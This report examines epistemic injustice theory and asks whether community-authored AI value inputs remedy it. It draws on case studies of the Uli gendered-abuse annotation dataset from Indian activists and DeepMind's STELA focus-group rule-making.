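# Community-authored values in AI alignment as a remedy for epistemic injustice

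## What epistemic injustice is, and where people's values enter an AI system

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the idea in a 2007 book of that name and divided it into two kinds. In one, a listener gives a speaker too little credit out of prejudice. In the other, people cannot communicate an important experience because their group had little say in forming the concepts that everyone shares. AI researchers have since taken up the idea. Language models now answer questions about law, illness, religion and family life for many people, and those who decide what a good answer looks like usually work for the company that builds the model.

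A few projects have instead asked members of marginalized communities to write, or help write, the guidelines, rules and tests that shape an AI system. Whether this repairs an epistemic injustice depends on what went wrong, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Credibility and concepts

Testimonial injustice, the simpler kind, occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. One of Fricker's main illustrations, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells, comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Ripley had something to do with the disappearance of her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf, because Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father understands what she says but dismisses it as female intuition and doesn't count her as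 someone who could know.

Hermeneutical injustice arises before anyone doubts the speaker. People use concepts, words and interpretive habits, which philosophers call hermeneutical resources, to make sense of their experiences and explain them to others. Some groups have far more influence than others over the shared resources. A group with little influence may have no name that outsiders recognise for an important experience, and sometimes no name at all.

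Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, who quit her job at an American university after a professor sexually harassed her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to say why she had left, but neither she nor the official had a term for what had happened. She gave "personal reasons", and the office refused her claim. Wood then found a group of women who compared experiences and decided to hold a public speak-out. They needed a name for its subject to advertise it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment". The women pressed for the term to enter general use, and eventually it did.

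Nobody in the insurance office had to be prejudiced for this to happen. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) describes hermeneutical injustice as structural, with no individual perpetrator. The professor also lacked the concept, but its absence benefited him and harmed her. Fricker adds that the two kinds of injustice reinforce each other. A group whose members are rarely believed contributes less to shared meanings, and so becomes harder to understand.

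### A gap, or a refusal

Between 2011 and 2013, four philosophers, Rebecca Mason, Kristie Dotson, Gaile Pohlhaus and José Medina, disputed this account. In Wood's story, nobody has the concept. They replied that marginalized groups very often already have the concepts, and that the problem lies with listeners. In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, Medina (2013) notes that long before anyone coined "homophobia", gay people had ways of signalling to one another that they were living under oppression. He calls it a dangerous fiction to imagine a time when nobody could see or express the wrongs of slavery.

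*Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) gives the more recent example of Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender, meaning without a gender. Other people in Ford's community understand this, but strangers look for a category to put Ford in and can't find one.

Dotson introduced the term contributory injustice in *A Cautionary Tale* (2012) for cases where a marginalized group has adequate concepts but dominant hearers refuse to use them. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Pohlhaus calls this refusal willful hermeneutical ignorance and argues that it lets people in dominant positions misread or ignore whole parts of the world.

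Fricker replies that she always meant the collective stock to include only meanings that nearly anyone can use and expect nearly anyone else to understand, so a group may have a rich vocabulary of its own that never enters the collective stock. Her example is Caribbean migrants to Britain after 1948 and their children. White Britons asked themselves whether to accept or reject the newcomers. The newcomers understood their own situation clearly and thought of themselves as British citizens, to whom the question did not apply. But Fricker holds that the uncomprehending hearer is normally not to blame. She treats motivated refusal as mostly a separate failing, in which people have the concepts they need but decline to apply them. She allows that the two overlap where a dominant group has suppressed the concepts themselves.

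Goetze distinguishes six situations according to who has the relevant concepts at a given moment. In Wood's, which he calls effacement, nobody has them. In others, the group has them but no outsider does, or some outsiders have learned them while others actively resist. Goetze counts all six as hermeneutical injustice because in each the person's experience fails to make sense when it needs to, either to her or to the people she is talking to. This settles most of the dispute over definitions but leaves open the question of blame, and therefore of what to do.

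If nobody has the concept, people have to make one, and Wood's group needed time, company and a safe place to talk to do that. More talk among the group's members does little if they already have the concept. The remedy then has to produce uptake among the hearers, meaning that they use the group's concepts in their own reasoning, decisions or systems. A company could run excellent workshops, learn a great deal about how a community understands abuse or disability, and still commit a contributory injustice by putting none of it into the product.

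In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work by Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl to divide the life of a hermeneutical resource into three stages: formation, access and application. During formation, people pool experiences and work out terms for them, as members of an online forum for bisexual people did through jokes, stories and memes. Access concerns whether the people who need a resource can find it, and whether it spreads. Application is the use of the resource in a particular situation. Each stage can fail by itself. For example, Chen and colleagues report that asexual people in Taiwan have several online groups and guides that explain asexuality, but the general population still ostracizes them.

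It is possible to write the shortfall down. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, treat each form of epistemic injustice as the distance between an ideal condition and the actual one. In simplified notation, let C be the collective stock of interpretive resources and M the part of it that came from the marginalized group. Their ideal for contributory injustice is M = C, and the deficit is

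C − M.

Their description in words, that the collective stock takes up all of the group's resources, suggests a slightly different sum. Let G be everything the group has to offer. The part missing from the collective stock is then

G − M.

This second version seems better because it falls to zero once others have taken up all the group's concepts, whereas C − M stays above zero as long as anyone else has contributed anything. Suppose a community distinguishes twelve kinds of online abuse and a platform's rules recognise three of them, leaving a deficit of nine. If the community then works out four more and the platform ignores those too, the deficit rises to thirteen, so the measured injustice grows when a community forms concepts that others don't take up. Nobody can really count concepts like this, and Quaresmini and colleagues call their scheme a deliberate simplification that does not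 capture everything wrong with the injustice.

### Better listeners or better institutions

Fricker's own remedy, proposed in 2007, was the virtue of hermeneutical justice. A hearer with this virtue stays alert to the possibility that a speaker seems to make no sense because the shared concepts are inadequate for what she is trying to say, not because she is a fool or talking nonsense. He gives her the benefit of the doubt and, where there is time, helps her find the words. Goetze adds a kind of humility, in which the hearer accepts that people in a different position may already have better concepts for their own lives than he does. He needn't agree with all of these concepts, but he should understand them before he criticises them.

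Elizabeth Anderson thinks this puts too much weight on individuals. In a passage that Goetze quotes, she compares personal virtue in the face of massive structural injustice to private charity in the face of mass poverty. Charity helps the people it reaches, but redesigning the institutions would be better. "Structural injustices call for structural remedies," she writes. Her remedy is integration, by which all groups should take part equally in making knowledge, with fair representation in politics, universities and journalism, and the education this requires.

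The two positions have since moved closer. Fricker wrote in 2016 that hermeneutical injustice calls for social policies and institutional arrangements as well as virtue, and in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* she asks for testimonial justice from police forces, juries and complaints panels. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* accepts that virtuous individuals are not enough but disagrees with Anderson that integration is the remedy, and some of Fricker's own material suggests a difficulty with integration. She cites an interview in which the novelist Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South, recalled that her parents taught their children to see white people as stunted and to treat their conduct rather like the weather. This was accurate moral knowledge, and the family had good reasons to keep it to themselves. A group may want time to work out its ideas in private,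 or may judge that sharing them is dangerous.

The structural side of the argument describes the problem in AI somewhat better. Fricker's virtuous hearer needs a speaker in front of him whose difficulty he can notice. The engineer who picks a training set, or the contractor who drafts a rule about hate speech, seldom meets the people their choices will affect, so good character doesn't help them notice those people's difficulties. Changing who writes the rule is a structural remedy of roughly Anderson's sort, since it lets people who were excluded shape meanings that others will use.

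### Where values get into a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. It picks up attitudes from this text, though most of it wasn't written to instruct a model. Developers then add material that people made for that purpose. This report calls it value input, meaning any human-made material used to show a model or its trainers what counts as good behaviour. Developers can add it in five main places.

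**Labelled data.** People sort examples into categories, such as abusive and not abusive, and developers use the results to train a classifier or to filter a larger model's training data. The labellers follow an annotation guideline, which is a set of written instructions for labelling. Much of the guideline's moral content is in its definitions. If the guideline leaves out a form of abuse that one community knows well, labellers will tend to miss it, and so will a classifier trained on their labels.

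**Preference ratings.** In what is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. In the basic version, the training uses the rater's choice but not her reasons for it.

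Medina distinguishes between informants, who supply information when asked, and inquirers, who frame the questions and interpret the answers. He accepts treating people as informants, but considers it unjust to treat them only as informants, because this lets them speak but keeps the more authoritative work for others. A rater who chooses between two answers on a scale that somebody else designed is an informant in this sense.

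In AI, a constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model or to make it check its answers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the original two-stage method, Constitutional AI, in 2022.

1. Researchers give the model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model produces an answer. A further prompt supplies a principle from the constitution and asks for a criticism of the answer in the light of it, and another asks for a revision. The researchers then train the model on the revised answers.
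2. The newly trained model produces two answers to each prompt. A model receives both, together with a principle, and outputs a judgement of which answer fits the principle better. These judgements do the job that human ratings do in the ordinary method: the researchers train a preference model on them, and use its scores to train the language model further.

In the 2022 experiments, people still supplied the ratings for helpfulness, and the constitution governed harmlessness. A constitution appeals to communities because it replaces many separate choices with a few pages of prose that anyone can read and argue about. But a model applies that prose, and how it interprets "dignity" or "respect" in a given comparison depends on what it learned in earlier training, which the community that writes the principle doesn't control.

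Developers can also add text to the model's input whenever someone uses it, or have the system look up documents and add them to the question. Neither method changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues used the second method to build a chatbot, Queerbot, with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan. They interviewed ten people, held design workshops with eight, and tested the chatbot with eleven, who reported that it helped them reframe hostile posts and put their own experience into words. The trial was small and concerned a community's access to its own resources; it doesn't show that hostile outsiders took up any of those resources. Instructions given at the time of answering are easy to write and change, but whoever runs the system can also delete them in a minute.

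**Evaluation criteria.** Finally, someone decides what to test a model for and what counts as a pass. A test doesn't change the model until a developer acts on the score, but developers can easily overlook a harm that no test covers.

### The case for participation, and its limit

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, researchers with posts at Google DeepMind and Google Research, make the fullest argument linking these entry points to epistemic injustice in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). They build on Fricker but note the complaint that she gave too little acknowledgement to the Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her. They describe four ways in which generative systems do epistemic harm. A system can repeat prejudiced falsehoods from its training data, help people fabricate new ones, or give some groups worse information than others, for instance depending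 on their language. It can also lack the means to interpret a group's experience at all, which they call generative hermeneutical ignorance.

Kay and colleagues illustrate the last with a set of images made with Midjourney that circulated in 2023. The images showed a time traveller taking selfies with people from many periods, including Native Americans and Japanese warriors, and nearly everyone smiled broadly at the camera, like modern Americans. In one, Aztec warriors smiled beside Spanish conquistadors. Kay and colleagues observe that both a developer's safety checks and raters' preferences can miss errors like this. A rater who finds a broad smile normal has no reason to mark it down.

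The argument for participation is that developers lack concepts that the affected groups have, and can acquire them by engaging with those groups in earnest. Doing so can also make developers aware of the prejudices that had kept them ignorant. Epistemic justice therefore gives developers a moral reason to adopt participatory methods, on top of any commercial one. Kay and colleagues apply this argument to alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. They see a high risk of hermeneutical injustice when dominant groups alone write the rules, because those groups are apt to mistake their own view for a neutral one. As evidence that participation can work, they cite a study by Rida Qadri and colleagues, who consulted South Asian users about text-to-image models and found erasures and misunderstandings of South Asian cultures. The study supports part of the claim, since it shows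 that affected people can find such faults, but it does not show that developers then fixed them.

Kay and colleagues acknowledge that participatory methods have well-known weaknesses and had not gained a meaningful foothold in the AI industry when they wrote. Where ignorance is wilful, they say, participation "may not be effective or even possible", and they call for more radical change without saying much about what it would be. This limit matters because their case for participation depends on a developer who listens, learns and then builds something better. Participation therefore works best with Fricker's innocent hearer, who would use the concept if he had it. On Dotson's and Pohlhaus's diagnosis, the hearer has had every chance to learn and has declined, and he can ignore a consultation too. In that case, it might help if the community had some power that did not depend on his goodwill.

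### Four questions for any project

Researchers may choose the categories in advance and ask a community to fill them in. The community's own concepts then do not enter the process, however many people take part.

Community-authored material is written by members of the affected community themselves. Researchers who consult a community and then write the text may represent it faithfully, but they keep the role of inquirer and leave the participants as informants.

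The test of uptake is whether the text changed the system. Showing that it did requires evidence about the system's behaviour, such as a comparison of a model trained with the text and one trained without it, or of a classifier's results before and after the text was used. Publishing a constitution does not reduce the deficit if no one trains a model on it.

It also matters who can revise the text, withhold it or profit from it. Communities change their views and their vocabulary, so a guideline that only the developer can edit will become outdated. A community may also prefer to keep some knowledge to itself, as Walker's parents did. Philosophers call it epistemic exploitation when people explain their own oppression, without pay, to those who benefit from it. In that case, the developer may get a better product while the community gets nothing it can use.

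## Annotation guidelines from South Asian gender-rights activists: the Uli dataset

Uli is a free browser plug-in that hides abusive text in several Indian languages. The name is Tamil for chisel. Two Indian organisations, Tattle and the Centre for Internet and Society, began work on it in June 2021 with funding from the investor Omidyar Network India. They wanted a machine-learning model that could recognise gendered abuse, which required labelled examples, and these were scarce outside English. So they asked gender-rights activists to help define abuse and then to label the posts. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in enough detail to follow the activists' ideas from the first interviews to the classifier.

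### What the activists counted as abuse

Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and focus groups over Zoom with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Participants repeatedly brought up the context of a statement: who made it, to whom, and what was happening in the world at the time. They also wanted a broader definition of abuse than the platforms used. A plug-in changes only what its user sees and doesn't remove posts for everyone, so participants accepted that the tool might hide too much of some kinds of speech. They wanted it to catch posts that platforms leave up because the posts break no rule.

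The activists defined gendered abuse broadly, to include any hate speech directed at a person of marginalized gender, even if none of the words concern gender. A caste insult directed at a Dalit woman would count (Dalits are the people whom the caste system long treated as untouchable). Under guidelines with separate categories for caste and sex, that insult would be labeled as caste abuse, which leaves out part of why she received it. *Making of Uli* (2022), a project newsletter from Tattle, adds that directed abuse drives journalists, activists and others like them out of public discussion, which is another reason to consider whom the abuse targets.

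The conversations also changed the team's understanding of the harm. An earlier newsletter, Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2021), reports that people were tired of posts they could neither ignore nor engage with, and warns that the tool should not interfere with jokes, counter-speech or messages of support.

Some of the activists suggested treating "Indian English" as a separate language, because Indians writing in English often switch languages mid-sentence or spell Hindi and Tamil words in Roman letters. Tattle's *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature* explains that people also disguise abuse by using English words that sound like Hindi or Tamil slurs. A filter built for American or British English would likely miss these words.

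Other things the participants said had less effect. Cheshta Arora (2023), in *…the tool is under development…*, gives an unflattering account of the project from inside the team. A three-hour online workshop to collect slurs produced long silences and ended half an hour early. Participants objected that images do more harm than text in the region and that only an urban, English-speaking elite uses Twitter. The dataset nevertheless consists of text from Twitter. In another conversation, a feminist technologist reviewing the planned features asked for simple filtering and a way to archive abuse as evidence, and wasn't much interested in detecting slurs by context. A team member replied that machine learning was a high priority, partly because the team had promised it to the funders.

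Arora and Prabhakar (2023), in *To think of interdisciplinarity as intercurrence*, concede that whether to build a machine-learning tool at all was never open for discussion. In Medina's terms, the activists were mostly informants on what to build, though they came close to being inquirers about what abuse is.

### Drafting the questions, then splitting one

Four members of the team, all of marginalized genders, drafted the guideline over three months. They labelled small batches of posts using a long list of categories, including transphobic abuse, body shaming, sarcasm and threats, to find where they disagreed in each round. Then they shortened the list, because the activists who would apply it had other work to do. They kept two questions: is the post gendered abuse, and does it contain explicit or aggressive language? They wrote the guideline in English and translated it into Hindi and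 Tamil, with speakers of each language choosing examples to match the English ones.

This is a mixed form of community authorship. The drafters belonged to the group the guideline was meant to protect, but they were also the project's researchers and decided which distinctions to keep.

The activists contributed to the guidelines when they began practising with them. The team put them in pairs, gave each pair a hundred posts and asked them to discuss every disagreement. Each pair did this two or three times. Some disagreements came from misunderstanding the guidelines. Others arose because the team had replaced all user handles with a placeholder, which hid whom a post addressed. The annotators imagined the missing context, and this affected whether they judged a post abusive.

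One of the newsletter's examples shows how this could happen. In the post, someone sneers that it is a normal day for the "Feminist and Victim card gang". The wording fits more than one situation, so a reader who imagines a man grumbling to his friends may find it merely unpleasant, while one who imagines a reply to a woman who has just described a threat will probably call it abuse.

The team responded by splitting the first question in two. Annotators now had to say whether a post was gendered abuse if its target was not a person of marginalized gender, and then whether it was gendered abuse if its target was. This specified one part of the context, the target's gender, that annotators had previously assumed for themselves. The change drew on the activists' own idea that the same words affect different people differently, and the team made it because the activists' disagreements had exposed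 the problem.

The split dealt only with the target's gender. Cheshta Arora recalls that the team told annotators not to mark "good morning" as creepy, though they could mark "you are cute" if it was directed at someone. She wonders whether a text can be creepy in itself or whether the creepiness lies in posting it repeatedly. Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) acknowledges that some "good morning" messages are not innocent. A woman who gets one from the same stranger every day knows it is part of a pattern, but a dataset of single posts cannot record that pattern.

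### Two definitions the wrong way round

The dataset paper explains its "directed" and "not directed" questions inconsistently. Arora and colleagues first explain that the "not directed" question captures outright misogyny, such as remarks about women's fitness for professional life, and that the "directed" question is wider and can include all forms of abuse. Their final list of tasks swaps these explanations, so that the "not directed" question covers posts that become gendered abuse only when aimed at gender or sexual minorities, which makes no sense.

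The January 2022 newsletter gives the definitions in the sensible order. The first label is for posts with gendered or sexual overtones, such as one encouraging men who face supposedly fabricated cases under "gender-biased" laws. For the second label, annotators assume the target is a person of marginalized gender or sexuality, and they may mark a post even when its wording is not gendered.

The annotators' answers also fit this order. Across the paper's appendix, they answered "only when directed" 5,956 times and "only when not directed" 1,035 times. If the final list were right, the second answer should be more common. The 1,035 answers are still odd, since a wider question should include everything the narrower one does. A few may concern posts that insult a man by referring to women's anatomy, which Tattle says came up during labelling. Two annotators gave well over half of the 1,035,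 which suggests that they understood the question differently from the rest.

Anyone reusing the data could also mix up the labels, because *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection in Indic Languages* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) numbers the two questions in the opposite order, so "label 1" in one paper is "label 2" in the other.

The wider definition would have made little difference to the tool as the team first planned it. According to the January 2022 newsletter, the plug-in would hide only the most egregious posts, those that got a yes on all three questions. A caste insult with no gendered content gets a yes on the question that assumes it is directed at a woman but a no on the question that assumes it isn't, so the plug-in would not have hidden it.

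### How far the annotators agreed

The posts came from about 1.3 million tweets dated 2018 to 2021. The team found these tweets by searching for slurs the activists had listed, following known abusers and collecting replies to prominent women. It scored them with existing abuse detectors and sampled across the range of scores, so that the dataset would include posts those detectors could not classify with confidence. Between March and July 2022, the activists labelled 7,638 posts in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil.

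On 6,058 of these, about a quarter, at least one annotator answered the two halves of the split question differently. The share was 40% in Hindi, 20% in Tamil and 18% in English. Under the original single question, those annotators could have given only one answer, which would have hidden the difference.

To measure agreement between annotators, Arora and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

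α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose 30% of all answers are yes. Two answers drawn at random will then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If two annotators judging the same item differ 21% of the time, alpha is 0.5. At an alpha of 0.258, the lowest in the study, they would differ about 31% of the time.

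| Question | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered abuse when not directed at a person of marginalized gender | 0.402 | 0.396 | 0.488 |
| Gendered abuse when directed at one | 0.258 | 0.314 | 0.411 |
| Explicit or aggressive language | 0.350 | 0.501 | 0.721 |

A common rule of thumb treats agreement scores below about 0.67 as too unreliable to use, and only one of the nine scores meets that threshold. In every language, annotators agreed less on the directed question than on the undirected one. This is unfortunate because the directed question captures most of what the activists' definition added.

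Arora and colleagues expected low agreement because experienced people differ about what counts as abuse, not because of vague instructions or careless labellers, the usual causes. At least a third of the annotators identified as coming from vulnerable religious and caste backgrounds, Muslim and Dalit, and a Muslim annotator may well read a post about Muslims differently. *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, a pilot study by Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, offers some outside support. It had crowdworkers relabel a widely used dataset and found no correlation between their underlying attitudes and their labels for sexism, but their ethnicity did appear to be related to their labels. If social position explains a disagreement, using training to eliminate it would remove knowledge that only some of the annotators had.

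The Uli figures don't measure how much of the disagreement was of this kind. Each language had only five or six annotators, so one person's habits can change the results substantially. One English annotator answered "only when directed" 547 times and yes to both questions 411 times. Another answered "only when directed" once and yes to both questions 279 times. They labelled partly different posts, and the paper warns against using these counts to compare annotators' opinions, but a gap that large seems at least as likely to come from different readings of the guideline as from different social positions. Sampling also differed between languages, which may partly explain the higher Tamil scores.

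### What the majority vote removed

Arora and colleagues trained their classifiers on the posts that only one annotator had labelled, about four fifths of the total. They tested the classifiers on the rest, which two or more people had labelled. Testing required a single correct label for each post, so they used the majority label.

The Uli team scored its classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that carry the label) and recall R (the share of labelled posts that the classifier flags) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). It calculated F1 separately for the yes and no answers, then averaged the two. The better model, XLM-T, which was pretrained on a large body of tweets, scored 0.70 on the directed question in English, 0.73 in Hindi and 0.85 in Tamil. The other, IndicBERT, scored 0.38, 0.59 and 0.77.

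These scores measure how well a model reproduces the majority's label. If three activists read a caste insult and only the Dalit woman among them labels it gendered abuse, the test set records it as not abuse, and a classifier that has learned to recognise what she recognises is marked wrong. The activists' labels were meant to bring in concepts that mainstream moderation had ignored, but majority voting can repeat that exclusion within the group. It also cannot settle a disagreement between only two annotators, and 484 of the English posts had exactly two.

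Arora and colleagues recognized the problem. They published every annotator's labels separately and said they would look for methods that don't flatten disagreement. But their own shared task shows how hard flattening is to avoid. In late 2023 they invited outside teams to build classifiers from the data, and a competition website automatically scored each entry against a file of correct answers. Nine teams registered and two submitted. The better team reached an F1 of 0.616 on the directed question, and 0.572 when it also used other datasets of abusive posts. Its classifier may have learned a different idea of abuse from those datasets, though one team's result is weak evidence for that.

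The Uli experiments didn't test whether activists' labels make a better classifier than other people's, because nobody trained a comparison model on ordinary crowdworkers' labels for the same posts. The best evidence that they do comes from Zeerak Waseem's 2016 study of hate speech on Twitter, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, which also used feminist activists as annotators. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, systems trained on the activists' labels outperformed systems trained on amateurs' labels.

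### Pay, credit and the licence

The team paid annotators by the post and let them leave whenever they liked. Twenty began and sixteen stayed to the end, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. Cheshta Arora writes that the team expected annotators to label forty posts an hour, which gave them ninety seconds to imagine several contexts for each piece of possible abuse. One annotator cheerfully congratulated the team on having built "a perfect torture machine". In each language, the team planned to collect one set of labels on 6,400 posts and three sets on another 1,600. At forty posts an hour, that is 280 hours per language, or nearly fifty hours for each of six people. Arora and colleagues say they found little guidance on what experts should earn for this work, and they leave fair pay as an open question.

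The Uli team credited annotators more generously than is usual in the field. Every annotator is a named co-author except one who asked to stay anonymous. The paper lists twenty-five authors, but the publisher's citation record for the conference version, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2024), stops after the first ten. Bibliographies that copy this record therefore omit contributors such as Dharini Priscilla, a Tamil annotator whom Tattle quotes elsewhere on how slurs differ between cities.

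The dataset has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone, including companies, use it if they give credit. Critics say such open licences enable extraction, and Tattle came to have doubts too. After platforms cut back their trust and safety teams, Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) argued that those companies should have made such resources themselves and should now pay to use them for content moderation. It also asked how to divide any revenue among the contributors. A year later, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry (2024) still listed Uli under open licences.

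### The tool and the data since 2023

The 2023 newsletter also announced that Tattle had switched off tweet redaction, the feature the activists had labelled data for. The plug-in had been out for about a year. Demonstrations had shown that its features didn't fit the way people used social media, mostly on phone apps, and the team had to ration its effort and computing power. Instead of using the machine-learning classifier promised to the funders, Uli would blur words from a list of slurs on any website. The feminist technologist had asked for this kind of simple filtering in 2021.

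Work on the list continued with four Indian partners: Khabar Lahariya, Point of View, Nazariya and Feminism in India. Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* (2024) reports that by April 2024 the list had more than 600 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on meaning, usage and severity. It also reports that trust and safety teams were using Uli's data to detect harmful content. The announcement still lists hiding whole posts as a feature of the plug-in, but Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026) describes the plug-in only as a way to redact abusive words.

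Users have more say over the list than they had over the guideline. They can add words and ask Tattle to remove others, and since January 2025 they have been able to sign up, see other people's contributions and download approved entries. Two early testers, both teachers, pointed out that a black patch could make people ask what was wrong with the word beneath it. *The Making of Hover-For-Metadata* (George, 2025) describes how this led to a feature that explains the word when the user hovers over the patch.

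Few people have the plug-in, however. ExtScope, which tracks browser extensions, counted 63 Chrome users on its *uli* page in June 2026. Tattle's workshops on online abuse reach many more people, with over 500 participants in the six months to March 2026.

The project has also moved towards language models. In December 2025 Tattle built a slur filter, among other safeguards, after studying data from the chatbots of two grassroots Indian charities. Tattle has also presented the Uli list in a talk on such safeguards. A list of slurs is much easier to add to a chatbot than the activists' guideline, but it leaves out the distinction the activists worked hardest on, because a word filter cannot detect whom the words are aimed at.

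## Rules drawn from focus groups with four underrepresented US groups: STELA

A few months after the Uli activists finished labelling, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to get rules for chatbots from members of the public. They recruited women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians in the United States, showed them conversations between a user and a chatbot, and asked what was wrong with the chatbot's answers. *STELA* ("SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment"; Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the replies into 38 rules and compared these with rules that AI developers had written on their own. Shakir Mohamed, one of the paper's six authors, also made the case with Kay and Kasirzadeh for participation as epistemic justice.

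The researchers wrote the rules from what participants said in the focus groups, so the rules are not community-authored. How much of the participants' thinking the rules reflect depends on the steps between the discussions and the rules.

### Conversations chosen in advance

Before speaking to any participant, the team decided to focus on toxic, harmful or hateful speech. It hired four experts from fields such as journalism, academia and civil rights law, and asked each for themes and examples of abusive language about a particular group. Their examples included calling Latinos "illegals" and implying that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene.

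The researchers then had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, write both sides of new conversations on these themes. Each prompt gave two or three examples in which a user lures a chatbot into an inappropriate reply, then named a theme. Most prompts asked for something "veiled" or "well-meaning but" wrong, because the researchers wanted borderline cases. They picked six to ten conversations for each session from hundreds of results per theme, sometimes combining two or toning down the wording.

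STELA left out the worst material to spare participants from reading it, and because nobody needs a discussion to decide that a slur is unacceptable. These are sensible reasons, but as a result the participants only judged mildly bad answers. They also didn't talk to a chatbot themselves. In *CALMA*, by contrast, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let people have their own conversations with a model and name the values they found there.

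### Two hours each

The focus groups had 44 participants: twelve women, nine Latinos, eleven African Americans and twelve Southeast Asians. All spoke fluent English, and each earned $150 for about two hours. An outside firm recruited them by demographic category, though *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, disputes that even a diverse sample can represent a community's beliefs.

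Participants first spent half an hour on a survey, in which they rated each conversation on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and could explain why. Then four to six of them met by video for ninety minutes with a professional moderator, discussed the conversations one by one and rated each again. The team held two such sessions for each of the four groups. Each session covered at least six conversations, which left at most fifteen minutes on average for each, or a few minutes per person.

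Participants had one real chance to change the agenda. In each group's first session, the moderator asked them what was missing from the themes, based on their own experience, and the researchers worked the answers into the conversations for the second session. In this step, participants were closer to Medina's inquirers than to his informants, although the researchers still selected the new conversations.

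Each participant went by two letters, and neither the moderator nor the researchers knew their names. This protected their privacy, but it also meant that nobody could credit them as authors, the way the Uli team credited its annotators, or easily ask them later whether a rule was right.

### From remarks to rules

Two of the authors took notes during the sessions and then worked through them separately. They sorted the remarks into four kinds: what was appropriate in an answer, what was inappropriate, what the chatbot should have said instead, and comments on the session itself. They wrote provisional rules from the complaints and the suggested improvements. For example, one participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", which became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept a rule even if only one of them had found it. Finally, they merged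 similar rules from different groups.

Merging three groups' rules about assumptions produced one that is clearer than any of them, but also stricter. The notes from the Latino group had led to a rule against making assumptions about users and their preferences. The rule from the women's group was against making "too many assumptions" about the user or what the user wants, and the one from the Southeast Asian group was against assuming the user's preferences. The merged rule forbids the chatbot to assume any qualities about the user, such as identity, preferences or intentions, unless the user has explicitly stated them. The women's version allowed some assumptions, which is probably closer to how people judge a conversation.

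The merged rule also leaves out the participants' reasons for objecting. In one conversation that the Southeast Asian participants discussed, a user from a rural part of the region asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, but when the user mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, it says they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't determine this and sent the user to someone who could. Another remark was that cost could decide whether a person goes to university at all, so "you just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat".

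They objected to a machine deciding whether someone is still disadvantaged, when a mistake could leave that person without a degree. It is hard to tell whether the merged rule covers this. The user had explicitly stated every fact the chatbot relied on. A rater might decide that the chatbot broke the rule, since the user never claimed to be well off, or that it followed the rule, since it only drew a conclusion from what it knew.

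DeepMind already had a similar rule for Sparrow, a research chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The rule required Sparrow to avoid making assumptions about the user and to draw only conclusions that the dialogue supported. The Sparrow team held no focus groups. They wrote their rules from published research on the harms of language models, with help from an in-house lawyer on legal, financial and medical advice. The STELA participants may have confirmed a rule that the developers had got right. But three of the six STELA researchers had also worked on Sparrow, and they may have heard a familiar rule in remarks that meant something more particular.

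### What happened to the Black schools

In another conversation, a user asks why African Americans are underrepresented in tech. The chatbot attributes this to the digital divide. When asked what that is, it says African Americans are less likely to have computers and internet access "due to socio-economic factors". A participant called the answer "partly correct" but said it ignored the fact that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools".

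That is a rival explanation because nobody decides "socio-economic factors", whereas the participant named a public authority and said what it withholds and from whom.

Bergman and colleagues use the remark to illustrate a wish for more context. Under the related rules, the chatbot should note when a social or political issue is nuanced, point users to useful outside resources and explain what gives its sources authority. The article quotes or paraphrases about fifteen of the 38 rules, with the full list in an appendix, and none of those fifteen mentions schools, state governments or unequal public services. A chatbot could follow all of them by adding that the digital divide is a complex issue with many causes and linking to a report. Under another rule, the chatbot should give multiple perspectives on social and political issues and clearly note if one side has a much stronger factual basis.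 Whoever applies that rule must decide whether the participant's explanation is a fact or just one perspective.

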